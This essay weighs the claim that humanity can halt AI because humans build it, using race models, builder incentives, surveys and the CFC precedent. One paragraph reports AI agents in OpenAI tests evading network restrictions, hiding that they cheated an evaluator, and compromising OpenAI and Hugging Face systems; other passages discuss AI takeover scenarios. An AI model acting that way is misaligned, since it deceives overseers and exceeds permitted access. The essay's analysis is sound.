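# Who is in control when "humanity controls AI development"?

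## The claim that humanity can stop AI because humans are building it

In debates about artificial intelligence, displacement means people losing power over their own future, whether to AI systems or to the few people who own them. The worry is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A small number of companies develop it. These builders, including their leaders, staff and investors, work under governments that can fund, steer or forbid parts of what they do. Researchers disagree about how likely displacement is and whether people could prevent it. A common argument for optimism is that AI, unlike an invading army, exists only because people make it.

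People often picture an AI takeover as an invasion by an army. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) retold three conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 men, and about two years later the Aztec empire of several million people had fallen. Francisco Pizarro set out against the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Europeans, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, in several battles against enemies with more cannons. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world even with few resources, only a modest lead in technology and cunning, little prior knowledge and quarrels in its own ranks. An AI might therefore not need godlike powers to do the same. Kokotajlo, who was not a historian,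 considered the cases suggestive but said they prove nothing about AI.

The reply to the comparison with Cortés is that people design, pay for and can switch off the data centres that AI systems come from, whereas the Aztecs had no hand in making his ships and steel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the worry about superintelligence, granted that humans have this head start. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), superintelligent machines could decide our fate as humans now decide that of gorillas, but "we get to make the first move". Yann LeCun made the same reply in June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He told the BBC that an advanced system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it", as Digital Trends reported. *Almost half of CEOs fear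 A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) set LeCun's view beside the fears of chief executives, nearly half of whom thought this could happen within five to ten years.

In the same month the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay for the venture capital firm a16z that AI is "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". These optimists all have other reasons for calm. Andreessen thinks that AI has no goals of its own, LeCun thought in 2023 that machines smarter than people were years if not decades away, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who work with AI. The reply is worth considering separately because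 it should hold even if those reasons fail. If AI did become dangerous, people would still be the ones making it and could stop.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the reply out formally. Written in steps, it would run roughly like this:

1. Humanity controls whether anyone builds frontier AI.
2. If frontier AI becomes a mortal danger to humanity, humanity will recognise the danger in time.
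3. Whoever controls a process, and sees in it a mortal danger to itself, will restrain it.
4. So if frontier AI becomes a mortal danger to humanity, humanity will restrain it.

Recognition here means a group's belief that AI development endangers it, held firmly enough to act on. Restraint means actually slowing, limiting or halting development; a petition or speech in favour of slowing down does not count. The rule about restraining what one controls has exceptions even for individuals, since smokers who know the risks go on smoking. It is still a fair rule of thumb, and the argument's weakness is elsewhere.

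An argument can have premises that all sound true and still reach a false conclusion if a word changes meaning between steps. Logicians call this error equivocation. For example, someone might argue that loud music in a block of flats will stop because the neighbours can turn it off, the neighbours cannot sleep because of it, and anyone who can turn off music that keeps them awake will do so. But the music keeps playing, because "the neighbours" refers first to the couple with the stereo and then to everyone else on the staircase.

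Andreessen's sentence allows the same shift in meaning. People build, own and use AI, but the engineers, shareholders and users are mostly different people, and Andreessen does not say which of them control it. LeCun's "you" covers both the person who realises that a system is unsafe and the person who then does not build it. They may be the same person in one cautious laboratory, but not necessarily across an industry.

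### What "humanity" and "control" can mean

"Humanity" has at least three uses. "Humanity reached the Moon in 1969" is about some humans, the crew and staff of one government's space programme. "Humanity needs oxygen" is about each human individually. "Humanity eradicated smallpox" is about humans acting together through institutions, chiefly the World Health Organization and national health services.

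Claims that humans control AI development differ in strength. The weakest is that development depends on human acts, so it would end if everyone involved stopped making chips, supplying electricity and starting training runs. A traffic jam depends on its drivers in the same way, yet no single driver can end it. A stronger claim is that a company can stop its own part of development by cancelling its training run. The strongest is that some actor has full control, meaning it can stop or redirect the whole of frontier development in time. The argument that humanity can stop AI because humans are building it needs this strongest claim, because a danger to everybody does not go away when one contributor withdraws.

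The conquest of Mexico shows how little control people gain merely because a conqueror depends on them. By Kokotajlo's figures, the army that took the Aztec capital in 1521 had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, drawn from peoples who resented Aztec rule. If the allies had gone home, the siege would very likely have failed. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too, so some of the conquered had helped make their conqueror. The peoples of Mexico had no body that could weigh the danger and decide for all of them. Kokotajlo sketches a similar course for AI, in which humans with AI advisers defeat other humans, and the advisers become the real rulers because enough people obey them to put down the rest.

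The table sets each meaning of "humanity" against what the argument asks of it.

| "Humanity" means | Does it control frontier AI? | Will it recognise the danger in time? | Is the danger mortal to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some humans: the builders | Each company controls its own part | Perhaps early, since they see the systems first | Yes if AI systems take over; not if power passes to the owners |
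| All humans, one by one | No; development depends on the acts of some of them | Unevenly | Yes |
| Humans acting together through institutions | Only if some institution can reach every builder | Only if that institution gets the information | Yes |

No single meaning of "humanity" gives a plain yes to every question. The claim that humanity can stop AI because humans are building it seems obvious when the word "controls" makes a reader think of the builders and "danger" makes them think of the whole species.

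In the loosest sense, humanity is in control as long as some human is. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses "disenfranchisement" to mean the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On this definition, humanity keeps its influence even if everything depends on "the dictatorial whims of a single human". The definition suits the paper's subject, which is the seizure of power by AI systems, and Bales mentions separately that a group of people might use AI to disempower everyone else. But it means that "humans are still in control" could be true even if nearly all humans had lost their say, so anyone who says it to reassure people must mean something more.

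### Who builds, who checks and who can stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the institutions around frontier AI, defines control more strictly. It requires "identifiable people and institutions" who can recognize that something is badly wrong, contest the decision behind it, and block or interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act. The ability to warn, audit or recommend a halt is not enough. The paper distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do it. LeCun's off switch is a form of technical control, while who may press it and who would have to agree are questions of institutional control.

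Rosenbacke and colleagues then observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop "sit in different hands", with no structure to connect them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can inspect the systems and warn of problems. Investors could put a price on the risk but more often reward speed, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders. Each company can slow only itself, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other company heads also said in September 2026, and the same is true of countries.

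The definition includes accountability, which is desirable but not necessary for this argument, since an autocrat who answers to nobody can still shut a factory. The question here is whether anyone could halt frontier AI, and for that the ability to stop or redirect it in time is enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more useful test. They treat an authority to stop that has never been used or tested as a claim and not yet a fact. By that test, a company's statement that it would halt a dangerous project is weak evidence that it controls even its own part of AI development, until it has halted something or rehearsed doing so under outside observation.

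They also recount a case of delayed recognition. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers, who were closest to the systems and had the best view of them, noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The incident was limited and it ended, but the second step of the argument assumes that people will recognise trouble in time, and how much time they have depends on how fast the trouble develops.

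### What a group needs in order to decide

Perhaps humanity as a whole could be the actor that stops AI development. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit and argues that a group must meet the same conditions as any other agent. It must have states that serve as beliefs about how things are and states that serve as goals, and it must be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A company can meet these conditions because its board receives reports, adopts aims and gives orders. States, courts and universities can meet them too. A crowd of pedestrians caught in a stampede cannot, and List considers it too amorphous to count as an agent, even though every person in it is one.

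Humanity is closer to the crowd than to the company, but Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that a group can have an ability without being an agent. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Barbara Vetter, Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, so together they have the ability to play a duet, even if they have never met. In the same way, humanity is able to make the Earth uninhabitable and is probably able to limit global warming. Collins takes such abilities to be real, partly because they do not reduce to a list of what each person could do alone. The result depends on how individual acts fit together, and many different combinations of people and acts could produce it. But a large unorganised group cannot make decisions, and Collins concludes that it cannot have obligations either.

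The case of AI is closely similar. Humanity can stop building frontier AI, in the sense that some human is able to perform each act that stopping requires. But the claim that humanity will stop once it sees the danger is a prediction about a decision that nobody is yet in a position to make. The ability to stop is no reason to expect that humanity will, just as Hannah and Jane's ability is no reason to expect a concert.

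Other philosophers disagree about obligations. Lawford-Smith notes, in a discussion of severe poverty, that Martha Nussbaum and Peter Singer are among those who assign duties to humanity or to the affluent as a group. Wringe argues in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* that worries about agency are no good reason to doubt that some obligations fall on everyone together. This dispute makes little difference to the forecast, because a group can neglect a duty it has.

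Wringe's later paper, *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents* (2025), is more helpful to the optimist. It considers harms that no existing individual or collective agent could have prevented, but that people could have avoided by acting collectively. Wringe argues that regret over such a harm can be appropriate, provided that people could have formed a suitable collective agent. Applied to AI, this gives a more exact version of the optimistic claim, which is that humanity can stop frontier AI if people already have a body that can decide for everyone, or can form one soon enough. The fact that humans are building AI does not settle whether they have such a body or could form one in time.

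### Two premises that would repair the argument

People who warn about AI also speak of humanity as a single decision-maker. On the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that it makes an enormous difference whether "humanity rushes ahead" to superintelligence or first takes the time to understand it (*Why don't you care about the values of any entities*). *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is a fuller example. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, writes that "humanity must decide" how far to go with AI. One paragraph later, he describes the current course as a race "driven by economic incentives of a few huge technology companies". On a quick reading, the two statements seem to conflict about who decides.

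Aguirre's "must" and the remark about companies are consistent if the first concerns who ought to decide and the second concerns who is deciding now. Aguirre argues that people can take control "via our governments", which would put hard caps on the computation that companies may use for AI. Governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of firms make the specialised chips, but Aguirre says the political and social will is missing. So Aguirre is not equivocating, but proposing a plan for humanity to gain control of frontier AI through institutions. The plan gives no reason to expect restraint if it isn't carried out. Aguirre also reports that large majorities want slower and more careful development, and the fact that development has not slowed in response is evidence against expecting restraint without such a plan.

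A defender of the original reply can answer that ordinary speech is full of such shorthand and that most of it is harmless. "France controls its borders" is true although hardly anyone in France has ever checked a passport. The border police answer to a minister, the minister answers to parliament, and voters elect the parliament. If the French come to see some cross-border traffic as a danger, they have a known way to get it stopped. Reasoning from "France controls its borders" is not fallacious, because institutions connect the many people at risk with the few who act. This seems right, so an argument that speaks of "humanity" equivocates only if no such connection exists.

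Either of two added premises would support the claim that humanity can stop AI because humans are building it. The shared-interest premise is that those able to stop AI development would lose so much in a disaster that they would stop once they saw the danger. Similarly, a couple playing a loud stereo in a block of flats have a reason to turn it off if their own baby needs to sleep. The public-authority premise is that the people at risk can make AI developers stop, as tenants can get the stereo turned off if the landlord answers the phone and has a key to the fuse box.

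The shared-interest premise is appealing because builders would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. But whether it is true depends on how they weigh the risk of dying against what they stand to gain, and their gains and losses differ from other people's. The premise also becomes harder to apply as the number of builders grows. If couples in five flats are all playing stereos, each couple may want quiet but find that turning off its own stereo changes little. Shared interest then leads to restraint only if the builders can act together, or if one is so far ahead that its own work makes up nearly all of the total.

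LeCun relies on public authority to control AI. In an interview that Gizmodo carried, he said that most companies are "just maximizing profits", that rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire, and that "it will be the same thing for AI". Narayanan and Kapoor give the reasoning behind such confidence. They write that firms in many industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors because other people bore the cost, which economists call an externality. The races to cut corners ended once regulation forced the firms to bear that cost themselves. Their recent example is self-driving cars. Cruise put its cars on the road aggressively, regulators revoked its licence, and it fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

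This is good evidence that public authority can bring an industry under control, but it applies only partly to frontier AI. Lawmakers could learn from each steamboat boiler explosion, but they may get no second attempt at a danger that could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also worry less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy applications, while fears of takeover are largely about the systems that the development race produces. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they concede that a company using AI might be so large that it could "take down civilization with it" before its poor attitude to accidents put it out of business.

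Both premises are claims about how people and institutions behave, so we can test them against actual cases. The industries behind CFCs and fossil fuels learned that their products endangered people far beyond their customers. OpenAI's board tried to exercise its authority over a single company, and California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and in the months that followed company leaders and staff asked governments to help slow the whole field down. The broadest case is the dealings between the United States and China. For each case, we need to establish who recognised a danger, whether they could stop only their own part or the whole, and what they would have lost by stopping.

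## What the builders and everyone else stand to gain and lose

The shared-interest premise is strongest for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such AI would have no particular reason to spare the people who made it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If the leaders of the industry believe that their product could kill them, they would seem to have a motive to stop.

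But people fear other outcomes besides extinction, and builders would not lose by all of them.

| Outcome | Company leaders and investors | Company staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Lose everything | Lose everything | Lose everything |
| Takeover by AI systems | Lose their power, perhaps their lives | Lose their power, perhaps their lives | Lose their power, perhaps their lives |
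| Seizure of power by AI's owners | Gain, if they are on the winning side | Mostly lose their say | Lose their say |
| Mass loss of work | Gain from higher profits | May lose wages but keep their shares | Lose wages, though goods may get cheaper |

An owner who could use AI to seize power would have no selfish reason to stop. Leaders and investors may still fear an AI-enabled seizure of power, since a rival company or their own government might be the one to succeed.

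Mass unemployment divides people less clearly into winners and losers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) describes several scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme one, society is richer than ever, but unemployment is higher than in a typical recession. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) says the economy grows 15% a year in that scenario, which would double it in about four and a half years. According to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, nearly one in five knowledge workers would have no job, and workers' share of national income would fall from 60% to 45%, while capital owners' share would rise from 40% to 55%. If total income doubled over the same period, workers as a group would receive 50% more than before and owners nearly three times as much. People who had lost their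 jobs would get none of the increase unless someone shared it with them.

### How much risk each person would accept

Even people who would lose equally in a disaster can disagree about whether to risk one, because they expect different gains if all goes well. Suppose that AI development ends in disaster with probability p and otherwise goes well. A person gains b if it goes well and loses L in a disaster, both measured against a world in which development stops. The expected gain from proceeding is (1 − p)b − pL, which is positive as long as

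p < b/(b + L).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that everybody would lose L = 10 in a disaster. A builder who would gain b = 5 accepts any risk up to 5/15, or 33%. A bystander with no stake in an AI company, who would gain b = 0.5, accepts only 0.5/10.5, or about 5%. If both believe the risk is 10%, the builder expects to gain 3.5 and the bystander expects to lose 0.55. The builder therefore wants to go on and the bystander wants to stop, even though they agree about the danger and would both die in the disaster. At any risk between about 5% and 33%, recognizing the danger gives the bystander a reason for restraint but not the builder.

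The gap narrows if builders care about other people. A builder who gains 5 would be as cautious as the bystander if they counted disaster as a loss of 100, as someone with children or a conscience could. The gap widens for people who expect to be worse off even if AI works as intended. An illustrator who expects AI to take over their work has a negative b and should refuse at any level of risk.

So far the builder has decided alone. If a rival is certain to launch at the same risk, and a builder who holds back gains only what the bystander gains, then launching first is worth (1 − p)5 − 10p and holding back is worth (1 − p)0.5 − 10p. The expected loss from disaster, 10p, is the same either way, so launching is better by (1 − p)4.5, which is positive at any risk short of certainty. At a risk of 50%, the builder expects to lose 2.5 by launching and 4.75 by holding back. It therefore launches,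 although without a rival it would have held back at any risk above 33%.

The cancellation is exact only if the builder's own launch adds no danger. If the rival's launch carries a 10% risk and the builder's adds to it, the builder still launches unless it would add more than 27 percentage points. The 33% limit applies only if the rival would stop when the builder does.

### What risk would be reasonable for society

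The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to put realistic numbers on the gamble. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), contains two models. In the simpler one, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones acknowledges that the risk figure is made up.

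Jones weighs growth against death using the value people place on staying alive. By standard estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, around six times the average person's annual consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because another purchase matters less to them and time to enjoy what they own matters more. Society should stop once the multiple reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10% divided by 1%, or ten.

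The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and the multiple rises from six to ten only once consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction adds up to about 33%. A higher coefficient means stronger risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and an accumulated risk of 4%. At a coefficient of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with an accumulated risk of 2%. If AI carries a risk of 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only five. The multiple is already six, so society should stop at once in all three cases.

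In the richer model, society faces the risk only once and gets permanently fast growth if it survives. The highest acceptable risk is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the 1.9% limit to no more than 2.6%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to 29% at a coefficient of 2 and 26.5% at 3, because each person then accepts one risk of death to reduce another. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summed up the results as 33% with log utility, "2% or less" with more risk aversion, and 25% with halved mortality.

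Jones's decision-maker is a planner who maximises the total welfare of identical people, so everyone who bears the risk also gets the growth. This is a sensible way to study what society should do, but we can't use it to predict what builders will do, because it assumes they face the same gains and risks as everyone else.

In Jones's brief discussion of unequal incomes, people who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more, so they should be less willing than the poor to gamble with their lives. By this reasoning, a billionaire founder should be among the first to call for a stop, which conflicts with the image of rich builders as reckless. At a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average values a year of life at 69 times their own yearly consumption. That person should reject 10% growth if it carries a risk of more than about 0.15% a year.

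Founders are probably after something other than consumption, though. Power, fame and the wish to finish a life's work can keep their appeal as a person gets richer. Jones also wondered in the 2025 slides whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. Longer life also appeals to people who have everything else. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped that powerful AI could cure most diseases and double the human lifespan within about a decade of its arrival, which is close to Jones's case of halved mortality.

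The public also hopes for cures. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 48% put curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. If the cures reached everyone, a bystander's gain would be much more than 0.5 and the two thresholds would move closer together. A 75-year-old with cancer might accept more risk than a healthy 35-year-old founder. The prospect of cures is the best reason to doubt that builders and bystanders want very different things. It is a weaker reason to hurry, since most people alive could wait a few years for a cure if the wait made AI safer. Jones leaves delay out of the models but remarks that it may be optimal to wait until the risk can fall no further.

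### Two models of a race

Waiting helps less if a rival presses on, and economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether rivals would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans do. The state that launches first pays a cost and, if the system turns out to be aligned with its aims, wins nearly the whole prize. If the system is misaligned, both states suffer the same catastrophe. A state launches as soon as leading is worth more than following. Because the catastrophe is equally bad for the leader and the follower, it cancels out of that comparison, just as 10p did for the builder with the rival.

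As an invented example, suppose a state loses 1 by launching, the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Competition makes a state launch once the prize is worth 1.25, because an 80% chance of 1.25 covers the loss of 1. Counting the possible catastrophe, launching is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", since states race there although even the winner expects to lose by it. If each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the upper limit rises to 51.25 and the lower one stays at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states act against their own interest, without deterring any of them from launching. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not fire survives, so a more destructive war gives each side more reason to wait.

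Fudenberg and Koh reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026). They asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without any government making them. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that limit, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, does not fall as the firm gets further ahead of safety, and may rise. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Firms that pace from the limit advance exactly as fast as safety research does.

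A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing as attractive as it is under the actual hazard, which may be rising. Lasting restraint is possible only if the effective hazard is at least as large as the extra profit growth from racing. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it loses its own growth while the rival's continues. When the effective hazard exceeds even this, a leading firm does better to slow down for a while whatever its rival does, and a race at full speed is no longer stable.

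If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the firms race when the effective hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1 they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do, and above 1 only pacing is stable. These figures have no natural unit of time, so annual rates may be easier to interpret. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and pacing together by 10%, with β again half of α. The firms can keep up pacing only once racing's annual chance of disaster reaches roughly 10%, and racing remains a stable outcome until that chance reaches roughly 20%. Their shared interest does eventually stop the race, but at a level of risk that most bystanders would find appalling.

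In the middle range both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh let the leading firm slow down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader's expected profits are about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start, and a profit-maximising firm will not accept even that small loss. The firms need some reason to expect restraint from each other, which may be part of what the heads of several AI companies wanted when they backed pacing in September 2026. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing, because pausing would mean forgoing growth for a long time while the existing systems remained dangerous.

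Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months late. If g = 1/2, a firm that secretly speeds up during a six-month lag gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. It keeps that lead because its rival can then match its speed but not exceed it. Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest lag that pacing can survive. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the limit is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.6 units at a hazard of 0.9. Openness therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

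The two papers differ mainly on what a player achieves by waiting. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will launch, so a state can only choose between coming first and coming second. Second place is worth almost nothing, and a state can't undo a launch. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again, and the follower still earns money. A leader that pauses also makes everyone safer, because only the most advanced system creates danger. Tan discusses a third model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players decide whether to race before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the first mover's gain.

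Commercial competition in 2026 looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. Several companies sell models of broadly similar strength, and none of the leading ones has gone out of business because it came second. Tan's model fits better if one system could give its owner lasting military dominance. Governments' beliefs about this matter more than whether it is true, because a government that expects to lose everything by coming second will race even if it is mistaken.

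Neither paper gives the public a say in the decision. Fudenberg and Koh's firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted others' losses. Each of Tan's states counts only its own share of the catastrophe. Tan proposes that whoever launches without an independent safety certificate should forfeit money deposited in advance. To align private decisions fully with both states' interests, the deposit would have to equal twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, an amount Tan concedes nobody could pay. The alternative is to share the prize, but with the numbers used above, the loser would have to receive about 49% of it, leaving the winner hardly any advantage.

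### Honest mistakes and the most optimistic laboratory

A race can go wrong even if every builder wants only what is best for humanity. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, whether the group acts depends on its most optimistic member, who is also the one most likely to have made a mistake.

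Suppose a system is too dangerous to launch, and each of five laboratories has a 20% chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable. If they judge independently, the chance that all five get it right is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one launches is 67%. With ten laboratories, it rises to 89%. Real laboratories read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes overlap, which lowers the chance. If they always erred together, it would be 20%.

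The decision rule makes a great difference. If the five laboratories decided by majority vote, a wrong launch would occur about 6% of the time. If each could launch alone, every laboratory would have to cut its own error rate from 20% to about 1.2% to achieve the same result. Extra care inside each company is therefore a poor substitute for a joint decision, even among people who share exactly the same goals.

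Tan links the curse to builders who trust their own precautions more than a rival's. If a state believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and the rival's has 70%, launching first seems to reduce the risk by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 10, which exceeds the launch cost of 1 even without a prize. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the builders who worry most have the most reason to hurry. Tan notes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have each justified their companies' work partly by saying that others would do it less responsibly, but they cannot all have the safest laboratory.

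### What builders and the public expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how far builders' expectations differ from other people's, comparing Anthropic's own staff with the American public. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, and 1,334 staff answered an internal poll the same month. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public in August and 44% in a further poll in September. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

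The difference between the views of Anthropic staff and the public is almost entirely about future AI. TecnoAndroid, in *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. The article points out a conflict of interest, because the value of AI companies depends on what people expect of the technology. An internal poll at a single firm may also partly reflect what colleagues say to one another.

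Anthropic's staff expect larger gains and larger losses than the public does. *Anthropic 内部调查*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that their answers implied US economic growth of 17.1% a year in 2030, against 5.4% for the public. Most staff also expected unemployment to be above 12% by then, compared with 4.2% now, while most American workers expected around 8% or lower. Yet 95% of the staff thought Anthropic would employ more people a year later. The builders in this sample have recognised one serious harm more clearly than the public has, and they continue to build. They may think the growth is worth it, or that their own work changes little while others carry on. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but most of the harm they foresee would fall on people outside their company.

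Frontier companies usually pay staff partly in shares, so staff also stand to gain money if their company grows in value. Those shares were among the stakes in the 2023 dispute at OpenAI. According to Truthdig, Anthropic went public in 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. At that price, an employee who held a thousandth of 1% of the company would own $15 million worth of shares. The company's filing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based on the value of the work that knowledge workers do worldwide. Some of what investors hope to gain is therefore money that employers now pay in wages. Despite the financial interest that staff have, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support work on pacing.

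The public worries most about job loss, the harm that builders share least. In the Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 people, 64% feared that AI would eliminate jobs, the most common fear in every state. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation ranked last among the fears, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. This weakens the shared-interest premise, because builders' fear for their own lives gives them no reason to prevent unemployment. Only 15% of the people surveyed trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about how to build and use the technology.

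Experts see a similar mismatch between who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The 272 participants considered 24 risks, from fraud to misaligned AI. On a scale of one to five, they generally rated the vulnerability of AI users and other affected people at four to five. Developers of general-purpose AI scored three to four, mainly because of lawsuits, damage to their reputation and regulation. Providers of chips, data centres and data scored only two on most risks. The experts assigned responsibility almost the other way round, giving developers and governments four to five and affected members of the public two to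 three.

Saeri and colleagues describe this as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost. The gap in vulnerability is only about one point and is an overall pattern across risks as different as privacy violations and weapons, so it does not show that developers would fare better than others in an extinction. Ordinary people are more clearly exposed to the risk that AI concentrates power in a few hands. Experts gave that risk an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if policies stayed as they were, and 11% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. However, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause that much damage.

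Steamboats and mines had a similar gap between those who caused a danger and those who suffered from it, until regulation made firms bear more of the cost. Saeri and colleagues point out that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability bridge this gap in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, and that comparable arrangements for AI are still new or missing.

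## CFCs and fossil fuels, two industries whose dangers became known

Airline passengers choose to fly, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and fossil fuels endangered people who had never bought them, so their history is a closer match for AI. In both cases, scientists identified the harm decades ago and the public learned of it. Countries have since cut emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95%, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels remain close to their highest level.

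### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s. Manufacturers welcomed them because earlier refrigerants could burn or poison people. By the mid-1970s CFCs were also used in air conditioners, insulating foam and, above all, aerosol cans. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

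In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained why such harmless-seeming gases could be dangerous. CFCs are so stable that nearly all of what factories had released was still in the air. They drift slowly up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and in 1971 researchers had estimated that losing 1% of it would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

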